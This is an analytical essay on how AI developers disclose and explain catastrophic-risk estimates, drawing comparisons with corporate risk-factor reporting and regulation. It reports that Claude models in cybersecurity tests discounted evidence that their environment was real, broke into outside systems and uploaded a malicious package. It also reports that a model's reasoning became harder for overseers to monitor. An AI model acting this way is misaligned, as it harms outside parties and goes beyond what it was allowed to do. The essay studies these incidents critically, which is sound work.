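OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic's reports but is structured much less like a safety case. It consists mostly of test results, followed by OpenAI's overall judgement about its safeguards.

The results themselves depend on choices that a number can hide. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a question in a test of dangerous knowledge, testers can't tell whether it knew the answer. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counts these refusals as successes. Suppose that a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25 (invented figures):

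| How to treat refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 60% |
| Left out | 80% |
| As successes | 85% |

OpenAI's method gives an upper limit on a model's ability, which is cautious when the danger is underestimating the model. But it can make a newer model seem more capable than an older one just because the newer one refuses more often. Martino Lena regards the choice of method as a decision about which error to prefer, and objects that OpenAI presents it as an ordinary technical method. This is a good example of why a number needs a written explanation.

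OpenAI also reported that overseers found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and a less reliable guide than before. It released the model anyway, with the model's own alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of this kind. That commitment shows what would change OpenAI's decision only if OpenAI also says how it will measure the loss.

OpenAI also makes comparative claims, such as in its safety overview, where it calls Astra "significantly safer" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. But if a new model gives half as many harmful answers per request and people send it four times as many requests, the number of harmful answers doubles. How people use a model can also change after its release. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the card on 29 September to cover its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It dates such additions, so readers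 can see what the original assessment covered.

The table compares the five assessments. None of the main verdicts is a probability.

| Document | Risks covered | Main verdict | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Misaligned actions by two models | Very low, but not fully negligible | Arguments about nine routes to disaster |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scheming | Models that fail the tests are almost certainly incapable of severe harm | Sixteen tests of ability |
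| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sabotage, automated research, weapons | From "very low" to "low" | Graded routes, a staff survey, tests |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment, automated research, weapons | Low for misalignment | A formula with verbal values, tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Cyberattacks and other severe risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Test scores, a judgement about safeguards |

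### Did the verdicts hold up?

A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk was very low. The facts supporting the verdicts are easier to check, and two sets of events in 2026 contradicted some of those facts.

The first concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters didn't run on the platforms through which contractors help train the models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic published its February verdict during this period, and later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

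After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a model to search the whole record for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 conversations. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test conversations picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A sample of 30 cannot rule out misuse in up to about 9% of the test conversations, at 95% confidence. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk in the real world, but it retrospectively raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

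Requiring a numerical estimate in February wouldn't have helped much, since the estimate would have left out the contractors too. The US regulators who reviewed BP's well made a similar mistake in not recognising that they lacked information about very large spills. Anthropic went back to check its own forecast, whereas those regulators had no duty to check theirs.

The other events were four break-ins, disclosed by Anthropic between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models' behavior was misaligned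 because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

These incidents don't refute the claim of "very low" risk, which referred to catastrophes, and they support one of Anthropic's central claims, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. But they weaken Anthropic's February argument that a model would struggle to carry out serious sabotage because detecting just a handful of attempts could lead the company to restrict it. That argument depends on someone noticing the attempts. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, three of which involved hacking real websites, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Anthropic could reply that it monitors everyday internal use more closely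 than tests.

The figures amount to one break-in for every 47,000 runs. This rate of dangerous behaviour was measured only in models that testers had asked to hack something, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. A developer could still publish a partial number like this alongside a qualitative judgement.

The incidents also fell outside the structure of Anthropic's case. None of the eight routes to disaster involves a model attacking a stranger's website during a test, and cyberattacks weren't among the main risks the August report assessed. Anthropic nevertheless cited incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" that month. The change was sensible, but an outsider couldn't have predicted it from the stated argument, and can't work out how many more incidents would raise the rating to "medium".

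### Putting a number on confidence

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used an established method called Assurance 2.0 to try to attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case, which argued that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify confidence, but the attempt showed them ways to improve the safety case. This gives the proposed rule some support, since a developer might learn from trying to estimate a number even if it ended up publishing an explanation instead.

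They also had language models act as a panel of experts who estimate, discuss and revise, so that others could repeat and inspect the process. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong. For example, when the SaferAI researchers simulated experts in a similar way, their estimated ranges were too narrow.

The arithmetic shows why the confidence matters. Suppose that Anthropic were 90% sure of each of its four load-bearing supports (all the figures here are invented). If the errors are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

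0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Without assuming independence, the chance lies anywhere from 60%, if the errors never overlap, to 90%, if they always occur together. The overall risk then has two parts:

overall risk = P(case holds) × risk if it holds + P(case fails) × risk if it fails

If the annual risk is 0.01% when the case holds and 1% when it fails, the independent version gives:

0.66 × 0.01% + 0.34 × 1% ≈ 0.35%

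A developer that calls a risk "very low" may mean 0.01%, the risk if its reasoning is sound, or 0.35%, which allows for mistakes in that reasoning. The second figure is about 35 times the first, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Anthropic's move to "low" in August, which it attributed to uncertainty, looks like a switch to the second meaning.

The calculation requires an estimate of the risk if the safety case fails, but the safety case contains almost no evidence about that because its purpose is to show that the case holds. The calculation also covers only the supporting claims that somebody thought to list. Before April 2026, Anthropic could have assigned a careful probability to every claim in its weapons assessment and still missed the contractors' platforms, because none of the claims mentioned them.

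## How could a company meet the rule without assessing the risk?

Anthropic seems to have overlooked its contractors' platforms by accident. A developer that wanted to avoid awkward analysis could leave such gaps on purpose and still publish everything the proposed rule requires. A false claim of compliance, like those the FRC found among British companies, would break the rule. The methods below are harder to deal with because they comply with its wording.

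### Five ways to comply on paper

The examples in the table are invented. They concern the risk that somebody uses a model to shut down a national payment system.

| Method | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Standard wording | "The science of AI risk is too young to support reliable estimates." |
| Omission | Nothing, because it has left attacks on payment systems off its list of severe risks |
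| Narrow definition | "There is a 0.05% annual chance of a shutdown through a flaw in the login software." |
| Weak number | "The annual probability is 0.1%", with no data or method |
| Permanent immaturity | "Our methods are still immature, and we will revisit this next year", every year |

A company that uses standard wording is the easiest to catch, because a reader can compare its explanation with those of other developers. It takes longer to catch a company that keeps saying the methods for assessing the risk are too immature. That may be true in the first year, and a reader needs the old reports to notice that nothing has happened since.

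An accurate estimate can still be misleading if it defines the risk too narrowly. If attackers could use 20 routes into the payment system, each with an independent 0.05% chance of success in a year, the total risk would be about 1%. A developer that measured only one route would report 0.05%.

A severity threshold can narrow the risk a company assesses in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count only under the second document. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that other safeguards cover smaller harms.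 Even the lower threshold could miss large losses, because it applies to single incidents and would exclude a thousand separate frauds that cost $1 million each and $1 billion in total.

Weak numbers may also reassure people more than they should. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes experiments in which investors read about the causes of a business risk. They were more willing to invest when the text included specific names and quantities, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A made-up probability of 0.1% in a detailed account of how an attack might unfold could have the same effect on a regulator, though regulators have more reason than investors to be suspicious.

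### When would a company give a number?

A simple model shows when a developer would prefer an estimate to a weak explanation. It would quantify a risk if:

Q + B < E + p × F

Q is the cost of producing the estimate, and B is the expected cost of publishing a bad number, for example from alarmed customers or a lawsuit that uses it as evidence. E is the cost of writing the explanation, p is the chance that someone catches a weak one, and F is the penalty.

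Suppose an estimate costs $400,000 to produce and $600,000 to publish, while a weak explanation costs $20,000 and carries a $5 million penalty if reviewers catch it (all figures are invented). If reviewers catch 2% of weak explanations, the expected cost of explaining is $20,000 + 2% × $5 million, or $120,000, against $1 million for the estimate, so the company will explain. If they catch 30%, the expected cost of explaining rises to $1.52 million, and the company will quantify the risk instead. The two options cost the same when reviewers catch 19.6% of weak explanations.

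The company has other options, which weakens the apparent argument for checking explanations. It could spend $30,000 on an invented number low enough to cause no alarm, or $300,000 on a careful explanation, which covers consulting experts and admitting to some uncomfortable gaps. In the table, reviewers catch 30% of the weak work they check and 2% of the rest.

| Option | Reviewers check neither | Reviewers check only explanations | Reviewers check both |
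|---|---|---|---|
| Careful estimate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Careful explanation | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Weak explanation | **$120,000** | $1,520,000 | $1,520,000 |
| Invented number | $130,000 | **$130,000** | $1,530,000 |

When reviewers check only explanations, the easiest way to comply changes from writing a weak explanation to inventing a number. Readers are probably worse off, because a weak explanation at least admits that there is no estimate. When reviewers check both explanations and numbers, the company writes a careful explanation, which is the right result if the data can't support a number.

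The middle column may be the most realistic. A reviewer can recognise boilerplate in minutes, but can't wait decades to find out whether an estimate of 0.1% was correct. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) cites an older argument that risk disclosures are hard to judge because no later event settles whether they were complete and accurate.

The model also assumes that reviewers never reject good work. If they wrongly rejected one careful explanation in five, the expected cost of a careful explanation would rise to $1.3 million, and the company would prefer to give an estimate however poor its data were. British investors who distrusted every departure from the governance code similarly pushed boards to comply rather than explain.

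Leaving a risk off the list costs a developer less than any option in the table, and it costs nothing unless someone also checks the list for omissions. Better reviewing makes omission more tempting, since the saving on each omitted risk rises from $120,000 in the first column to $300,000 in the last.

### Risk factors in American annual reports

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began requiring US companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports. The section should describe the most significant risks of investing in the company, but the company doesn't have to quantify them.

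*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyses 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Software sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them accounted for virtually all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal financial controls, and risk factors. Text on risk factors grew gradually until 2004, jumped in 2005 and then kept growing. By 2013 the median company had added almost 2,300 words on the topic.

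The researchers also measured characteristics of the text. The table compares the medians for risk-factor passages with those for text on business topics, such as performance or property, that companies didn't write mainly to satisfy a disclosure standard.

| Measure | Risk factors | Business topics |
|---|---|---|
| Words in sentences that reuse an eight-word phrase from last year's report | 86% | 65% |
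| Words in sentences with stock phrases common to many companies | 29% | 23% |
| Specific names, places, dates and figures per 1,000 words | 14 | 54 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 19 |

Companies copied from their own past reports much more than they shared stock phrases with others. For AI, this suggests that a company claiming immaturity year after year might be a bigger problem than standard wording. Some repetition is harmless, because a risk may not have changed. The shortage of numbers is also partly natural, because there are more figures to report about revenue than about risk. But 1.3 numbers per 1,000 words is very low even for text about risk, and companies had no duty to explain why there weren't more.

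The SEC's requirement probably caused much of the growth. Dyer and colleagues found almost no text of this kind in 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, before or after 2005, though those companies may differ in other ways. Companies for which the new requirements were less relevant also wrote more, and their additions were often especially repetitive and vague. The proposed rule could likewise lead a developer that has little to say about a risk, but must publish something, to write repetitive and vague text.

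The text did carry some information, however, because companies with more volatile shares wrote more about risk, as they should. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one finding, because the study is so broad. None of the measures directly shows whether a passage was useful to a reader.

Hope and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, and the dates, times, percentages and sums of money, in the risk-factor sections of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They divided each section's count by its length to score how specific it was. Accounting students rated 95 of the sections by hand, and their ratings broadly agreed with the software's scores (a correlation of 0.51).

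Share prices moved more in the three days around publication when the risk section was more specific, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the specificity score was associated with an extra move of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average move of 4%. To check whether companies with more specific risk sections have more volatile shares anyway, the researchers tested each company's 2006 score against its price moves from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and found no effect.

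Sums of money and dates mattered most, while names of people, places and organisations had no clear effect on their own. That gives some support to a rule that pushes companies towards numbers. Specific text also seemed to help professional forecasters. Morgan Stanley analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share as well as a central forecast. If analysts know when they are unsure, a wider gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should go with a larger error in the central forecast. In a sample of 627 cases it did, but only for companies with specific risk sections.

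Hope and colleagues found, however, that companies with more to lose from revealing secrets, measured by their spending on research and development, wrote less specifically. They detected a market reaction to specific wording only among companies that spent nothing on research. AI developers spend heavily on research and can also argue that details would help attackers, so their explanations might be vaguer than those of the average listed company.

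Companies faced some pressure to be specific. An SEC official told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that its warning about pension assets was "too broad and generic" and didn't make clear why the risk was unique to the company. In 2015 investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its rival Overstock. Yet in the years Hope and colleagues studied, risk sections grew faster than the number of specific details in them.

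Investors may also have missed useful information in companies' reports. Economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording of annual reports strongly predicted later changes in share prices but had little immediate effect, according to BloombergQuint. When most of a report stays the same from year to year, the few sentences that change deserve the most attention, and readers of AI risk reports could look for them too.

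Under the proposed rule, each listed risk would create more work, so AI developers would have a reason to list too few. Companies that disclose risks to investors have the opposite incentive, because American law protects them from some shareholder lawsuits if they warned investors about a risk.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, as OpenAI set out at the time: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. It graded each on a scale from low to critical. On 15 April 2025 the company removed persuasion. Since then, it has tracked a risk only if it meets five criteria:

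- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's high threshold for severity.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing can feasibly be done to undo it.

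OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It pointed to its definition of severe harm but didn't go through the criteria one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws that help people see where online content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release.

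They report that Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

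OpenAI had also created a list of "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet its criteria but need more study. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, but not persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected most strongly to the omission of persuasion, because he thought its inclusion had been one of the best features of the original framework and similar frameworks lacked it. He also thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that a company can describe in detail.

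An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, since the same ability can do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But his argument is about how to control the risk, and it doesn't show that the risk is too small to assess.

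Under the proposed rule, OpenAI would have had to produce a written assessment of persuasion in March 2025 and either give a number or explain why it had none. By May it would not have had to do either. OpenAI's criteria for tracking risks make this likely to happen again. A risk can count as "measurable" without a known probability, because the term refers to tests of a model's abilities. Even so, a developer that tracks only measurable risks will exclude many of the hardest ones to quantify before it has to explain anything. The last criterion has a similar effect on slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

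No such rule existed at the time and OpenAI published its reasons, so this isn't evidence that the company was evading a duty. California's SB 53 would now require a developer to justify a similar removal if it were a material change. A developer that had never listed persuasion would still not have to explain the omission.

Google DeepMind (2025) took a different view of the risk and added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The EU Code's fixed list of risks also includes manipulation, so OpenAI brought it back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. But OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and it was linking to the version without persuasion when it announced Astra's Critical rating in September 2026.

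In the document for regulators, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It doesn't say this about manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency". It sets three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the EU's AI Office may have seen more.

The fixed list kept the developer from omitting the risk, but the developer then gave immaturity as its reason for not assessing it. OpenAI also argues, more specifically, that monitoring a released model is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing it before release. That may well be right, but monitoring also produces data that a company could use to begin estimating the risk. It could report how many influence operations it found, how many people they reached and how those figures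 compare with the year before.

### When a language model writes the explanation

The annual reports that Dyer, Hope and their colleagues studied date from 2013 or earlier, before language models could write this kind of text. In the incentive model, free drafting seems to make hardly any difference, because boilerplate was already cheap. If a weak explanation cost nothing instead of $20,000, the company would start to prefer quantifying at a 20% chance of being caught instead of 19.6%.

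The larger effect would be to make weak explanations harder for reviewers to catch. The score that Hope and colleagues used is informative partly because a writer usually needs to know something to include a date or a sum of money, but a language model can add plausible details without that knowledge. It can also reword last year's excuse so that no eight-word phrase is repeated, or give every developer a differently phrased version of the same empty reason. When reviewers check both explanations and numbers, a weak explanation that costs nothing to write becomes the cheapest option again if the chance of catching it falls below 6% ($300,000 ÷ $5 million).

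AI also makes honest risk assessment cheaper. The experts that the SaferAI researchers simulated with AI were overconfident, but such tools would make it harder for a developer to claim that even a rough attempt was too much trouble. The developer would still face the cost of publishing a bad number. If AI cut the cost of a careful estimate from $400,000 to $50,000, complying would still cost $650,000 in total, and the company would still rather explain.

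Reviewers can use the same tools to compare each explanation with last year's and with those of other developers. That should expose repetition even when the wording has changed, but it is less useful for detecting made-up claims. Claude Mythos 5 could check Anthropic's draft risk report against internal documents and messages. An outside reviewer whose model had only the published text could not tell whether a developer had really consulted the twelve experts it mentioned.

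## Who would judge the explanations, and with what consequences?

Anyone with access to the developer's records could quickly check whether those twelve experts existed. But few outsiders can demand those records, and the people best able to understand them often have no power to act on what they find. A weak explanation will have consequences only if somebody can see the evidence behind it, recognise the weakness and act on it.

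### Investors

British shareholders could punish weak explanations but mostly didn't until they lost money. Investors in AI developers have even less reason to read explanations carefully, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. California's legislators weren't trying to protect investors. Their law, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't count a fall in the value of shares towards the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

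A large pension fund might be an exception. Suppose it has $500 million invested in an AI developer and $100 billion in other companies (invented figures). An attack on payment systems that cut the value of those other companies by 1% would cost the fund $1 billion, twice its stake in the developer. The fund would therefore have good reason to question the developer's explanation. But it would need staff who understood cyberattacks, and if it disliked the answer, it could do little more than sell its stake or vote against the directors, assuming it had a vote.

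### The European Commission

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains. It can also restrict access to a model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

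The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Under the proposed rule, somebody would similarly have to read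 what a developer chose to publish, decide whether it is good enough and, if not, ask for more.

It is less clear that the Commission would do this for a missing probability. Its requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, and legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

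The AI Office also has to hear about incidents before it can use them to challenge a developer that says it has no data on misuse. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the legal duty to report is uncertain.

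Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, but more access wouldn't be enough. Martino Lena points out that the Code of Practice lets providers decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much detail to give. An official could read every internal email about a missing estimate and still have no standard for rejecting the provider's reason.

The Commission should have time to check whether developers keep their promises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. If a developer said in 2027 that it would estimate a risk within six months and didn't, officials could still act in 2030, though the model would have been in use for years by then.

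### State attorneys general and the courts

In the United States, state attorneys general hold the power to punish developers. The table compares their powers with the Commission's. The dates and penalties for the three states come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | In force from | Maximum penalty | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
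| EU | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The Commission, which can test models itself |
| California | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, with no required audit |
| New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The attorney general and a new state office, with no required audit |
| Illinois | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The attorney general and an annual independent auditor |

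The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. All three states apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

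The previous model of a company's incentives shows how much the size of the penalty matters. A weak explanation saved the company $280,000 compared with a careful one. If a law treated weak explanations as violations, the company would write a careful one only if:

chance of being caught × penalty > $280,000

To deter weak explanations, reviewers would have to catch at least 28% of them if the penalty were $1 million, or 9% if it were $3 million. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a 1 in 2,000 chance of being caught would be enough. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds would be higher.

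Federal penalties could eventually be larger. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a single violation lasting a year. The bill would also create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce.

California could already enforce a version of the proposed rule against a developer that adopted it voluntarily. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. If OpenAI's framework promised a written reason for every missing probability, the state's attorney general could sue when OpenAI left one out. Unfortunately, the risk of a fine gives companies a good reason to keep such promises out of their frameworks.

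Attorneys general employ lawyers, who may not know whether a developer could have estimated a risk. New York's approach is more promising here. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. Large developers will fund the office's work, and it could use the money to hire people who understand the assessments.

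Members of the public can't bring cases for penalties under any of the three state laws. By contrast, courts examined environmental impact statements because opponents of dams and ski resorts could sue. If an attorney general is busy or unconvinced, a judge may not see a developer's explanation until somebody is harmed and sues for compensation.

### Auditors

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits of developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On 7 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law to require such audits.

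From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers will have some idea of how thorough the audit was.

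An Illinois auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means checking whether the developer published what it had to and followed its own procedures. An auditor reviewing an explanation could confirm that the developer consulted twelve experts and that they disagreed by a factor of 100, but wouldn't necessarily determine whether the disagreement was a good reason to publish nothing.

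*The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have licensed verification organisations assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An organisation could conclude that a company had honestly explained why it couldn't quantify a risk, but that its safeguards against that risk were still too weak.

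The White House has taken a voluntary approach, releasing a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with some of the leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step and a path towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

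If developers adopted the proposed rule voluntarily, an auditor who found an explanation inadequate would have no way to overrule a company that disagreed.

Qualified auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expect that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Because the field is small, experts often move between the companies and the organisations that scrutinise them. Of the 13 people who wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law in November, one now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives developers' incident reports. An adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but someone who hopes to work for a developer might hesitate to call its explanation inadequate.

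*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should do the assessments at first because no independent private market for them exists yet. Private assessors would take over gradually, with government approval, and the government would always keep the power to step in if they failed. This arrangement would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Any assessor will also struggle to keep up because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

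### Evaluators and insiders

Independent evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have expertise that many auditors lack, but they usually depend on the developer's permission. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in the way weak arguments should be criticized, but Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing those criticisms. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic didn't give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, but it could reverse that decision just as quickly.

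Outside critics can read what a developer publishes, and some do so very closely, as thezvi did with Anthropic's August report. They can embarrass the company or complain to an attorney general, but they can't see what it left out.

A company's own staff can judge its explanations. If a developer announced that a risk couldn't be quantified while an internal memo put it at 3% a year, the employee who wrote the memo would know about the contradiction even if auditors missed it. In California, that employee could report the announcement as a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. If the company retaliated, the employee could sue. Once the employee showed that the report had contributed to the punishment, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way even without the report.

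SB 53 itself protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A salesperson who saw the memo, or a safety researcher who went to a newspaper, would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

The UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told members of Parliament on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A public hearing like this can force a company to answer a direct question, such as whether it has an unpublished internal estimate.

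### What verification needs

Some think it is too early for much more than disclosure. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument has some merit, since nobody yet agrees on what a good explanation for a missing AI risk estimate looks like, and regulators could learn from a few years of examples. But most British companies' explanations were still poor after nearly three decades of practice at writing them.

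The expert report that led to SB 53 gave a less optimistic view of transparency. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called transparency insufficient on its own, citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) uses that passage to argue against SB 53.

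The Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), builds on the same idea. Ziosi and colleagues defend a division of labour in which companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while governments check their claims. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step, mainly because the law will produce evidence for better policies later. They also think California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework.

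British MPs want to go much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK, which has no law on frontier AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to examine models, of independent verification, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but notes that it isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

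The committee is right that someone has to be able to act on the disagreement. For the proposed rule, this power matters most when an explanation is good. If a developer shows convincingly that nobody can estimate a serious risk, a reader who can only demand a better explanation can do nothing more. A regulator with the committee's powers could restrict who uses the model until more is known about the risk. But developers might be less candid with a regulator that could block a release.

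### Secrets and redactions

A developer can have a legitimate reason to hide part of an explanation. If it writes that it can't estimate the risk to payment systems because its monitoring rarely catches stolen accounts, it explains why the number is missing but also reveals to criminals that they could use stolen accounts with little chance of detection. The explanation is often more sensitive than the number would have been, since an attacker learns very little from "0.5% a year".

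California and New York let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore redact the entire text of an explanation and say only that the contents might help attackers. Readers could not tell whether the developer had removed the text because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

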